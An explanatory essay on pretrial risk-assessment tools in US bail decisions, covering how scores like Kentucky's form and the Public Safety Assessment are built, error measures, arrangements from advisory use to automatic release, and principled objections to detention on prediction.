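# Pretrial Risk-Assessment Algorithms: Rejecting Them, Using Them as Aids, and the Role of the Human Judge

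## What is decided before trial, and what does a risk-assessment tool tell the judge?

A pretrial risk-assessment tool is a formula that uses recorded facts about an arrested person to estimate the chance that the person, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. American courts have used such formulas since at least the 1970s. The estimate goes to the judge who makes the pretrial release decision, which determines whether the person waits for trial at liberty, under conditions, on bail or in jail. Defenders think a statistical estimate is a better basis for jailing or freeing someone than the person's wealth or the judge's intuition. Opponents include a coalition of more than 120 civil rights organizations, which declared in 2018 that courts should not use the tools for pretrial decisions at all (Desmarais and Lowder, *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, 2019).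 Much of the argument depends on how free the judge is to disregard the estimate.

### The first appearance

Police book an arrested person into jail, and a judge, magistrate or hearing officer then decides on release, usually within a day or two. California law generally allows 48 hours, not counting Sundays and holidays. But in many places, one in three people arrested for misdemeanors (minor offenses) waits three days or more, according to *Why People Sit in Jail for Days Before Their First Bail Hearing*, an article by The Bail Project, a campaign group.

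The proceeding is short, and the accused may have little part in it. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found in 2017 that up to 45 people in a row went through video hearings of one to two minutes each, before a hearing officer and an assistant district attorney. They almost never had a lawyer and were often told not to speak. Smith's *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (2026) treats the county as typical of an assembly-line approach to bail. Half of US states still do not guarantee a lawyer at this stage, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organization that campaigns on the issue.

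In some places, judges make pretrial decisions outside a courtroom. Kentucky judges decide by telephone, as Albright explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, reads the facts to the judge, who rules in a few minutes without the accused on the line. In the four Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues studied for *Triage Score* (2026), nobody talks to the judge. The judge logs in to an online system, reads the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record found in a search, and then enters a decision.

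Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, found that bail hearings in four Illinois counties lasted four to six minutes in 2022, and that judges gave no reasons in 49 to 88 percent of decisions, depending on the county. After Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, hearings in which the prosecutor asked for detention had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes, and the judge always gave reasons. Other hearings stayed about as short as before.

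Under bail law, a judge is supposed to set the lightest terms that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe. The aim is not to punish, because no court has yet found the person guilty, and the Supreme Court has called detention before trial "the carefully limited exception" to liberty. State laws also list factors to weigh. In Texas these include the nature of the offense, the person's ability to pay and the safety of victims and the community; laws elsewhere mention jobs, character and relationships. Smith complains that these lists have little to do with practice. Harris County's hearing officers mostly took the bail amount from a schedule that fixed it in advance for each offense, and departed from the schedule in about 18 percent of cases in 2015. In misdemeanor cases, the judges who reviewed the hearing officers' amounts a business day later changed fewer than 1 percent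 of them.

A judge's mildest option is release on recognizance, in which the defendant promises to return to court and deposits no money. The judge can attach conditions to release, such as regular check-ins, drug tests, staying away from a victim or wearing a GPS monitor. Under cash bail, the defendant must deposit money to be released. In most states, someone who cannot raise the full amount can pay a bail bond company a nonrefundable fee, typically 10 percent of the bail. The judge can also order detention without bail.

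California still has cash bail. For the year to June 2025, the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) lists about 82,000 pretrial releases on bail, excluding Los Angeles, and about 67,000 by a judicial officer's order, either on recognizance or with monitoring. In a further 132,000 cases, the person signed a promise to appear and left straight from the jail.

Bail that a person cannot pay amounts to detention. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay, and spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can lead someone to lose their job, and the lost income can lead them to lose their housing.

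Detention also affects whether a person is convicted. Prosecutors may offer a plea to "time served", which lets a person who pleads guilty go home at once, while one who maintains their innocence stays in jail. In the Harris County study that Smith relies on, Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson concluded that detention made a guilty plea 25 percent more likely for reasons unrelated to guilt. They estimated that about 17 percent of the detained misdemeanor defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if they had been free.

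### How a tool is built

The makers of a risk-assessment tool collect records of people whom courts released before trial, note whether each one missed court or was arrested again, and look for recorded facts that correlate with those outcomes. They use regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much each fact adds to the odds of an outcome after allowing for the other facts. They usually round these weights to whole numbers, so that a clerk can add them up, and divide the range of totals into bands such as low, moderate and high. The rate of missed court dates among past defendants in a band then serves as the estimate for a new defendant in that band.

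The records limit what the estimate can show. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and many crimes lead to no arrest, so a forecast of rearrest is partly a forecast of what police will do. The records also can't show what detained people would have done if released, a gap that statisticians call the selective labels problem. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the researchers who built this widely used tool gathered 1.5 million cases and could use about half. In the other half, the person had been detained or the data were incomplete.

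Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the field in *Man and Machine* and conclude that most deployed risk-assessment tools use old, simple statistics rather than modern machine learning. The only working exception they could identify is a parole system in Pennsylvania. They suggest, plausibly, that more powerful methods may find few hidden patterns in a handful of plain inputs such as age and prior convictions, and that courts may be wary of models that are hard to inspect.

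### A worked example from Kentucky

The one-page form that Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013 shows how a risk-assessment tool works. The state's pretrial agency built it, and it has 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total.

Police arrest Dale, a hypothetical 21-year-old, for shoplifting, a misdemeanor. He moved to the county four months ago and has a full-time warehouse job. He is already awaiting trial for drug possession. Last year he missed a court date in an earlier misdemeanor case, which ended in a conviction and a fine.

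| Fact about the defendant | Points | Dale |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address, or under 12 months in the area | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case | 1 | 0 |
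| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 2 | 2 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so Dale's 13 is at the top of the moderate band. If he lost his job and had no other support, he would score 14 and become high risk, with the same criminal record. If he kept the job but had no pending case, he would score 6, which is still moderate. Pretrial officers passed on only the band, so a judge on the telephone could not tell a 6 from a 13.

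Some of the inputs have odd definitions. An address counted as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's own phone, confirmed it. "Abuse" meant three or more drug or alcohol convictions in the past five years. The weights also changed. Until March 2011, a pending case counted for five points and a missed court date for four.

### Score and recommendation

Dale's 13 points are a prediction, and they don't settle what a judge should do with him. To turn scores into recommendations, somebody has to choose a policy about what to do at each score.

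Kentucky makes the difference easy to see, because the state adopted the score first and the recommendation later. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without cash bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands, and left the points alone. About 90 percent of cases fell in those bands, whereas judges had been granting release without cash bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a legislature content with existing practice would have recommended release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. Under that policy Dale would have had no recommendation in his favor, on exactly the same prediction. (The choice had consequences: the recommendation changed judges' decisions even where they already knew the risk band.)

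Naming the bands involves a similar choice. Desmarais and Lowder give the example of a score that corresponds to a 20 percent chance of missing court. Data cannot settle whether 20 percent is "high", because that depends on how many missed court dates local officials decide to tolerate.

A risk score also does not show whether bail or monitoring would change the outcome. Imai and colleagues object that it estimates only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. Someone who is likely to forget a court date may need only a text message reminder. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cites research in which reminders improved appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent.

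### The Public Safety Assessment

The PSA has nine inputs, a few of which it uses in more than one form. It keeps three tallies: for failure to appear (missing a required court date, where the court responds with a warrant or something similar), for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest. These are the points, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020):

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
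|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction (one or two / three or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
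| Missed court in past two years (once / more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

A conversion table then converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, and the third to a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is raised at four points. Dale's four points for failure to appear convert to a score of 4, and his seven for new arrest convert to a 5. His two violence points are too few to raise the flag. Losing his job would not change his scores, because employment and housing are not among the PSA's inputs. Turning 23 would take two points off his new-arrest total and lower that score from 5 to 4. Every input comes from records available at booking, so staff do not need to interview anyone, which California counties gave as a reason for choosing the PSA.

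*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) followed 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. Among released people, 90 percent of those at the lowest risk level for failure to appear made their court dates, compared with 48.5 percent at the highest. On the scale for new arrests and charges, 92 percent of those at the lowest level avoided both, as did about 60 percent at the highest.

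The PSA does not include a release recommendation. Each place writes its own decision-making framework, also called a release conditions matrix, to turn the scores into one. The matrix is a grid with the failure-to-appear score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. Each box holds a level of release, from recognizance up to close monitoring. Judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and other local officials fill in the boxes, so a person with the same scores can get different recommendations in two counties.

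Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research leaves detention out of the grid because it considers the grid relevant only after a judge has decided to release the defendant. Jurisdictions do not always keep these decisions separate. Utah's framework includes recommendations on release and bail as well as monitoring, and a 2019 survey reported in Movement Alliance Project's *How Assessments are Used* found that 73 percent of 91 jurisdictions used a tool to decide on release or detention.

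A 30-year-old with a clean record who is arrested for murder scores only 1 and 1, with no violence flag. Many local frameworks therefore call for the judge to consider stricter conditions for certain serious charges, whatever the score.

Judges can also disregard a low score. Volunteers from the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice watched 167 detention hearings in Cook County, which includes Chicago. About 30 percent of the accused had low PSA scores, and judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80 percent of those, according to WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026). The volunteers watched only detention hearings, most of them over gun possession, so the figure is weak evidence about low scorers in general.

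Courts use these tools widely. All 58 of California's trial courts have one, and 37 counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) or are moving to it. The state's pretrial agencies produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. New Mexico had the PSA in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* puts the national total at hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

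### Measuring the errors

Suppose a court releases 100 people, so that everyone's conduct can be observed. A tool had rated 20 of them high risk and 80 low risk.

| | Missed court | Came to court |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 8 | 12 |
| Low band | 8 | 72 |

The 12 people in the high band who came to court are false positives. If the judge had jailed everyone in that band, those 12 would have sat in jail unnecessarily. The eight people in the low band who missed court are false negatives.

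Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure. This tool got 80 out of 100 right, but a rule that called everyone low risk would have got 84 right. Researchers mostly report other measures.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If the tool's makers had assigned a 10 percent chance of missing court to the low band and 40 percent to the high band, the tool would be perfectly calibrated here, since 8 of 80 and 8 of 20 missed court. Yet 12 of the 20 people labeled "high-risk" came to court, so a well-calibrated tool can easily produce many false positives.

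AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who missed court than to a randomly chosen person who came, counting a tie as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The example has 16 × 84 = 1,344 possible pairs of one person who missed court and one who came. The tool ranks 576 correctly and ties on 672, so its AUC is (576 + 336) ÷ 1,344, or about 0.68. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for real pretrial tools.

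The AUC summarizes a tool's performance over every possible cut-off, so it cannot show where the cut-off should be. Lowering the cut-off flags more of the people who will miss court, but also more of those who would have appeared. A judge who jails everyone in the high band will learn of the false negatives, because missed court dates and new arrests are recorded, but not of the false positives, because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have appeared. McKay suggests that this imbalance may push judges toward harsher decisions.

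## What part can the human play, and what must be true for each arrangement to be justified?

Albright places decision systems on a four-step scale. At the first step, the judge gets no information from an algorithm. At the second, the judge gets a prediction, and at the third, a recommendation as well. At the fourth, a rule built on the algorithm determines the outcome. Albright points out that studies in which an algorithm outperforms judges compare the fourth step with the first, although in practice a human usually makes the final decision.

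The scale leaves out two arrangements that are important to the debate. Under presumptive use, the tool's output stands unless the judge gives an adequate reason to depart from it. Under one-way automation, the tool's output can release a person without a judge's decision, but only a judge can detain someone.

### One defendant under six arrangements

Dale, the hypothetical defendant arrested for shoplifting, scored 13 on Kentucky's old form. Suppose his county follows the state's 2011 policy, which favors release without cash bail for scores up to 13.

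| Arrangement | Who decides | Who must give reasons | Who answers if Dale misses court |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | The judge | The judge, if state law requires it | The judge |
| Prediction only | The judge, knowing that Dale is "moderate risk" | The judge, if state law requires it | The judge |
| Prediction and recommendation | The judge, knowing also that the policy favors release | The judge, briefly, when departing from the policy | The judge, who can share the blame with the policy's authors after following it |
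| Presumptive use | The policy's authors, unless the judge finds a strong reason to depart | The judge, in full, when departing from the policy | The policy's authors, or the judge after a departure |
| One-way automation | An official who checks Dale against fixed criteria, or a judge if he fails them | Nobody for a release; the judge for a detention | The authors of the criteria |
| Full automation | The authors of the rule, in advance | Nobody | The authors of the rule |

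The last column covers only a missed court date because the opposite mistake, needless detention, stays hidden under all six arrangements.

Without a tool, the judge hears about the pending drug case and last year's missed court date, and might well set bail at $500. A rating of "moderate" gives the judge one more fact to weigh. A recommendation also changes how much blame the judge risks for a mistake. In Albright's account, a judge who frees Dale on the legislature's recommendation can point to the legislature if he disappears. A judge who goes against a harsh recommendation is more open to blame than one who never had a recommendation. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

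Kentucky's judges could override the 2011 recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the pretrial officer on the telephone. Presumptive use differs mainly in which reasons count. To hold Dale, a judge would need to cite something the form leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. The pending case and the missed court date would not be enough, since they already account for nine of his 13 points.

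Under one-way automation, what happens to Dale depends on the court's cutoff for automatic release. If the court releases everyone with up to 13 points, an official sends him home within hours without a judge reviewing his case. If the cutoff is 5 points, he waits for a judge.

Under full automation, Dale could go to jail because he lost his warehouse job, if the rule detained everyone in the high band. He would have nobody to tell that he starts a new job on Monday.

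### What each arrangement has to show

An aid is worth having only if a judge decides better with it than without it. An accurate tool does not guarantee that. If a judge jails everyone the tool rates high risk and follows instinct about everyone else, the tool adds some detentions and prevents none, however good its predictions are. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, which favors the tools as a supplement to the judge's discretion, warns of a similar pattern, in which judges are much more likely to override a recommendation to release than one to detain.

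Deciding whether it is better to jail or release someone also requires a way to compare the harms. Jailing a person until trial does less harm than releasing them when *p* × *m* is greater than *h*, where *h* is the harm of jailing them, *m* is the harm of one missed court date or new arrest, and *p* is the chance that they will miss court or be arrested if released. This means that *p* must be above *h*/*m*. Someone who thinks a jail stay is a quarter as bad as a new arrest should want to jail people whose risk is above 25 percent, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad should want to jail nobody, since no risk can exceed 100 percent. Court records can help estimate *p*, but people have to decide how to value *h* and *m*.

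That is why full automation needs the recommendation to be right, and not just the prediction. A tool can estimate Dale's *p* perfectly and still jail him wrongly, because the rule's cut-off is in the wrong place or because a text message reminder would have brought him to court. The errors that come from ignoring facts the form leaves out must also do less harm than the errors judges make when they consider those facts.

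Rejecting the tools also requires an argument, because courts will still jail and release people by some other method. Opponents need to show that the unaided judge, or some other rule, is better or more legitimate. Dalakian (2018), in *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL*, complains that critics of the tools seldom compare them with judges. He quotes a New York judge whom a defense lawyer had pressed to keep to the nine factors in the statute: "you get a sense that this defendant is just going to take a hike." Dalakian calls such reasoning a black box, as opaque as any secret algorithm, and supports cautious experiments with the tools, with safeguards.

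Rejecting the tool can still be defended despite this comparison, for two reasons. First, a person can hold that only another person may take away someone's liberty, and accept some extra errors as a result. Second, someone who distrusts both scores and judges' instincts can defend rules that limit judges' discretion. Illinois adopted such a rule when it abolished cash bail, which took that option away from judges in every case, whatever the defendant's score. A state could also release everyone arrested for certain minor offenses.

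Presumptive use rests on the narrower claim that judges' overrides are, on average, worse than the recommendations they replace. Suppose judges jail 100 people whom the tool recommended releasing, and 25 of them would have missed court or committed a new offense if released. The overrides prevent 25 failures but cause 100 jail stays, so they are worse than the recommendations if one failure does less harm than four jail stays.

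The case for a presumption depends on the quality of the overrides it would stop. Judges who must give an adequate reason will still override when they have one. If judges' hunches are poor and their stated reasons are good, a presumption should do better than either advice or full automation. But if their best overrides rest on impressions they cannot put into words, the presumption will stop those overrides.

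### Slobogin's presumption

The law professor Christopher Slobogin makes the fullest case for binding the judge. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023), he argues that courts should treat the results of a well-validated tool as "presumptively dispositive". Except in unusual circumstances, a court would detain a person before trial only if the tool rated that person high risk.

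Slobogin offers this as a compromise. Some scholars want to abolish pretrial detention, or at least cash bail, but he thinks American voters fear crime too much to accept ending detention entirely. A rule that detained only high scorers would still free many people now held before trial. In the Cook County data he relies on, the PSA rated 7 percent of arrested people as high risk for missing court and 8 percent as high risk for a violent crime.

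Slobogin argues that if the tool is only advisory, judges, most of whom face elections, will drift back toward detention. He cites Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where release rates rose sharply after a change in the law and then gradually fell again. Judges there faced no penalty for ignoring the tool, and the state's supreme court had declared that its guidelines did not limit their discretion.

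He also cites figures on 2,298 arrested people in San Francisco:

| Group | PSA recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |

The judges were far harsher than the tool, and the increase in harshness was smallest for white people. Slobogin takes this as a sign that a binding PSA would reduce both detention and bias. Presumptive use would have changed many decisions, but because of the selective labels problem, we can't conclude from these numbers that the judges were wrong.

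The presumption applies only if the tool's makers train it on local data and re-evaluate it periodically, and if it is well calibrated and good at telling higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. If so, only "extremely persuasive evidence" should rebut the result. In Slobogin's examples, a judge could detain a low scorer who has threatened to kill his wife if released, and could free a high scorer who now has a job and a car, neither of which he had when he missed court twice before. The second example is less exceptional. Many defendants can point to some improvement in their lives, and if a job and a car are enough, defendants will often rebut the presumption.

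Critics object that a score built from other people's records ignores the individual. The law professor Vincent Southerland wants courts to hear defendants' own stories, in place of the algorithm or at least beside it. Slobogin replies that stories can backfire. A judge may hear about a deprived childhood and conclude that the person is dangerous, or may find middle-class defendants easier to sympathize with. A lawyer can also read and challenge the PSA's inputs, while judges almost never write down their reasons before trial. This is a fair point against relying on stories alone, but it is weaker against a judge who must explain any departure from the algorithm in writing, which Slobogin's own scheme could require.

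His cut-off is harder to defend. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, and judges in one survey put that at about 45 percent certainty. Slobogin thinks prolonged detention should require about the same level of risk, and he mentions another survey in which people wanted 60 percent. Few PSA scores correspond to a risk that high. In the New Mexico data of Severson and colleagues, the failure rates at the highest levels were about 52 percent for missed court and 40 percent for new arrests or charges. The true figures may be higher if judges had already detained the riskiest people at those levels. On the observed rates, a 45 percent standard would allow detention only at the top of the missed-court scale, and a 60 percent standard would allow none. Slobogin might be content with so little detention, but it would make the fearful public he has in mind much less likely to accept his compromise.

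Kentucky's experience also shows that a legal presumption of release may not constrain judges in practice. The state's bail statute, in a copy held by the National Conference of State Legislatures, says that a court "shall order" release on recognizance or unsecured bond for a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear and is unlikely to endanger others. (An unsecured bond is a promise to pay if something goes wrong, with no money up front.) But the court must consider the risk assessment along with other factors, so a judge can still find that a defendant with a low score is not low risk.

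### Release without a judge in Kentucky

In an opinion article for The Hill, *In US bail reform, justice-by-algorithm can only go so far*, Stevenson reported that Kentucky's judges ignored the presumption of release more often than not. She drew a different lesson than Slobogin did, arguing that courts should use the tools to select a group of defendants for immediate release without a bail hearing, and should never detain anyone solely on the algorithm's result. Detention would require a proper hearing, with evidence and a defense lawyer.

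This is one-way automation, because the criteria can release people but cannot detain them. It is attractive because its errors are visible. If the criteria release the wrong people, missed court dates and new arrests will appear in the records, and the court can tighten the criteria. The arrangement is justified only if release under the criteria does less harm than judges' decisions about the same people would have done. Judges must also not become harsher toward the remaining defendants because the criteria did not release them.

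Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in Administrative Release, under which pretrial officers freed eligible people on recognizance without calling a judge. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, describes three tests for eligibility. The arrest had to be an ordinary one, not, for example, one on a warrant for missing court. Every charge had to be on a list of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors. The person's two main PSA scores had to add up to less than 8, on a scale from 2 to 12. About 21 percent of cases passed all three tests.

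Dale would have failed because, although shoplifting was on the list, his PSA scores of 4 and 5 add up to 9. An officer would have called a judge about him as usual.

Albright compared eligible and ineligible cases in the same counties, before and after the program arrived, across 99 of the state's 120 counties. Judges had been granting release on recognizance in only 20 percent of eligible cases, although the state regarded the defendants as low risk. The program raised that share by 50 percentage points and cut the group's total time in jail by more than 40 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. For each additional missed court date, the group spent 26 fewer days in jail.

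The trade-off looks less favorable for people who would otherwise have had to pay cash bail. Albright estimates that, in this group, the change led to one new rearrest for every 10 people it spared a longer jail stay. By the standard above, the program was justified for them if one rearrest does less harm than 10 longer jail stays. Most of those stays would have been short, so the two harms are closer in size than they may seem.

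These results support release without a judge more than they support the score. About 75 percent of cases had a score below 8, but only 34 percent had eligible charges, so the list of charges excluded far more cases than the score did. A rule without the score might have done nearly as well, but the study cannot show whether it would have.

The program still runs and is now called the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, according to Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*, a web page with information from June 2026. Pretrial specialists may release low- to moderate-risk people "without contacting a judge", and the protocol now covers certain Class D felonies, the state's least serious felony class, as well as misdemeanors. It has been mandatory statewide since January 2017. Before that, each judge could choose whether to allow it, according to Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release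 Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*. The same document says that the option is for people who have not previously missed court, which is a second reason Dale would not qualify.

During the Covid pandemic, the state's supreme court issued an order extending release without a judge to some people charged with felonies, under supervision, as Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release* recounts. Arnold Ventures paid for the development of the PSA, so it is not a neutral source.

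In Kentucky, people who qualify for automatic release don't have to wait for a telephone call to a judge. For everyone else, the state still uses the tool as an aid in that call. Darcy (2026) explains in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* that the judge now receives the police citation, the criminal history and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation. If staff can't reach the judge in time, they record the attempts and try again later.

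### California's Senate Bill 10 and Proposition 25

California came close to adopting a similar system for a much larger population. Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2018, would have abolished cash bail and had a new agency, Pretrial Assessment Services, sort arrested people into low, medium and high risk. Most people arrested for misdemeanors would have gone home within 12 hours with no risk assessment at all. For the rest, California Courts' *Summary of Release and Detention Process Under SB 10 (Bail Reform Legislation)* (2018) sets out what would have happened at each level:

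- **Low risk:** the agency had to release the person on recognizance before the first court appearance, "without review by the court".
- **Medium risk:** the agency followed a rule written by the local court, which could exclude some medium-risk people but not all of them.
- **High risk:** neither the agency nor a judge could release the person before the first court appearance.

The law also made exceptions to the agency's power to release people, including for domestic violence and serious felonies. One of these exceptions would have applied to Dale, because he was already awaiting trial in another case.

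SB 10 used scores to detain people as well as to release them. A high score was enough to keep someone in jail until the first court appearance, and no judge could change that. After that, a person could be held until trial only if the prosecutor asked for detention and the judge found clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough, and stated the reasons on the record. But a high-risk rating for public safety, together with a circumstance such as a recent conviction for a violent felony, created a presumption of detention that the defendant had to overcome. The judge also had to give "significant weight" to the agency's assessment when deciding whether to hold someone until the detention hearing. SB 10 thus combined automatic release, automatic short-term detention, a presumption of detention and advice to the judge.

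The law never took effect. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25, and the law was on hold until the vote. In November 2020, 56.4 percent voted against the law, according to Ballotpedia's *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*.

KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020) reported that law enforcement groups mostly opposed the measure, as did many progressive groups that wanted to end cash bail but feared that the new system would jail more people. JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020) reports that the Los Angeles outlet KNOCK.LA objected to the "ethically dubious" algorithm, the power the law gave to judges, and the growth it promised for probation departments. The Advancement Project supported the measure because it would free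 people jailed only for lack of money.

Voters decided all of this with a single yes-or-no vote, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of release without a judge. They may have been voting on cash bail, the algorithm or the judges' powers of detention.

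## Is it wrong in principle to hold people on a statistical prediction?

Some opponents of risk-assessment tools would reject even an accurate one. They think it is unjust to jail unconvicted people because of a formula's prediction, or expect the formula to help keep jails full however well it predicts. These objections are separate from complaints about error and racial bias, which better data might in theory resolve.

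### Who rejects the tools

*Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (Simonite, 2020) reports that the Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit, advocated algorithms in place of cash bail for years and helped them spread to most states. The Institute withdrew its support in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) explains that it had expected courts to release more people once data showed that most of them come back to court and stay out of trouble. Some places did release many more, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The Institute's staff wrote that they "were wrong" to include the tools in their plans for reform.

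The institute had always opposed using the tools to decide who stays in jail, and it now also opposed using them to choose conditions of release, such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. Its main reason was that the tools' data reflect racism in policing and in the courts. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) attributes such reversals to concerns that the tools were raising detention rates and widening racial disparities. Evidence could settle those concerns because they are about results.

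The coalition of civil rights organizations that came out against the tools in 2018 wants courts to end cash bail and release most accused people without any tool. For courts that use one anyway, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* lists limits, including these:

- The tool must never recommend detention. If it does not recommend immediate release, it must recommend a hearing.
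- In most cases it must release people automatically or recommend release on recognizance.
- Judges need not see scores that do not favor release.
- If an independent audit does not find that the tool has reduced detention, the court must stop using it until someone recalibrates it.

Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, explain at greater length the same position that the tools should preferably have no role and should be strictly limited where they remain. Their account is sympathetic, since they helped develop the coalition's statement. They add that some opponents might accept a tool as part of a larger package of reforms.

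Human Rights Watch, an international campaign organization, is less accommodating. It expects safeguards to erode once reformers lose influence, and cites the federal sentencing guidelines as a warning. The guidelines were meant to remove bias and inconsistency, but the organization believes they made sentences harsher and racially discriminatory.

These organizations would all let a judge jail some people accused of serious crimes until trial, provided there is a contested hearing first. This weakens some of their arguments, because a judge who finds someone too dangerous to release is also making a prediction.

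### Jailing people for what they might do

One argument starts from the presumption of innocence:

1. The state may jail a person only for wrongdoing that it has proved.
2. Before trial it has proved nothing, and a crime or missed court date in the future is not yet wrongdoing.
3. So the state may not jail a person before trial because of a prediction.

The argument applies however good the prediction is. Even if a perfectly calibrated tool put Dale's chance of missing court at 90 percent, he still would not have missed it.

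The usual reply is that the first premise is false. States also confine people to prevent harm, without blaming them for anything, as when they quarantine someone with an infectious disease. The Supreme Court took this view in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), classing pretrial detention as regulation rather than punishment. On this account, the presumption of innocence governs who has to prove what at trial and doesn't settle what the state may do before then.

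The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that if the purpose of detention is prevention, it should apply equally to everyone who is equally dangerous. Suppose Dale has a neighbor who has not been arrested but is just as likely to commit a crime in the next three months. Hardly anyone thinks the police may jail the neighbor, so the state needs a reason to treat Dale differently, and the obvious ones fail. His arrest may be evidence that he is dangerous, but the estimate of his risk already takes it into account. If the arrest instead makes his liberty count for less, the court is treating him as guilty. Mayson concludes that the state should restrain a defendant as dangerous only if it could justify restraining anyone else who posed the same risk.

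Missing court is different, because only defendants have court dates and a court usually needs the accused to be there. The argument from innocence is therefore weaker against holding someone who would flee than against holding someone who might steal again. But Robinson and Koepke point out that the tools predict any missed court date, not flight specifically, and that most people who miss one do so because they missed a bus, couldn't find childcare or misread the schedule. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites national figures in which only 3 percent of released felony defendants failed to appear and were still missing a year later.

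This argument applies to human judges as well as algorithms. The New York judge who got "a sense" that a defendant was going to "take a hike" was also relying on predicted conduct, and so is any judge who detains someone after the kind of hearing that the coalition favors. In effect, the organizations narrow the argument by allowing a prediction to justify detention only if it rests on specific facts that the prosecutor can prove, such as a threat against a particular witness. This position is reasonable, but it is an objection to one kind of evidence and no longer to prediction itself.

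A formula can even help the opponents' case, because it exposes how small the risks are on which courts hold people. A judge can call someone "a danger to the community" without giving a percentage. Virginia officials used a grid that recommended detention for everyone in the highest of six risk levels, including people charged with nonviolent misdemeanors (the Pretrial Justice Institute reproduces a 2018 version). At that level, 37.1 percent of released people missed court, were arrested or failed in some other way. So of every 100 people the grid recommended jailing, about 63 would have done nothing wrong.

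Megan Stevenson and Mayson tried to find out how high a risk would justify detention. For *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), they asked people to choose between spending various periods in jail and being the victim of various crimes. The answers implied that even a short jail stay is a grave harm, so only someone with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime should be detained. In the terms used earlier, *h* is large relative to *m*. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people whose risk is that high. Unless judges can do so without a tool, the finding is also an argument against detentions based on their judgment alone.

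### Judging a person by other people's records

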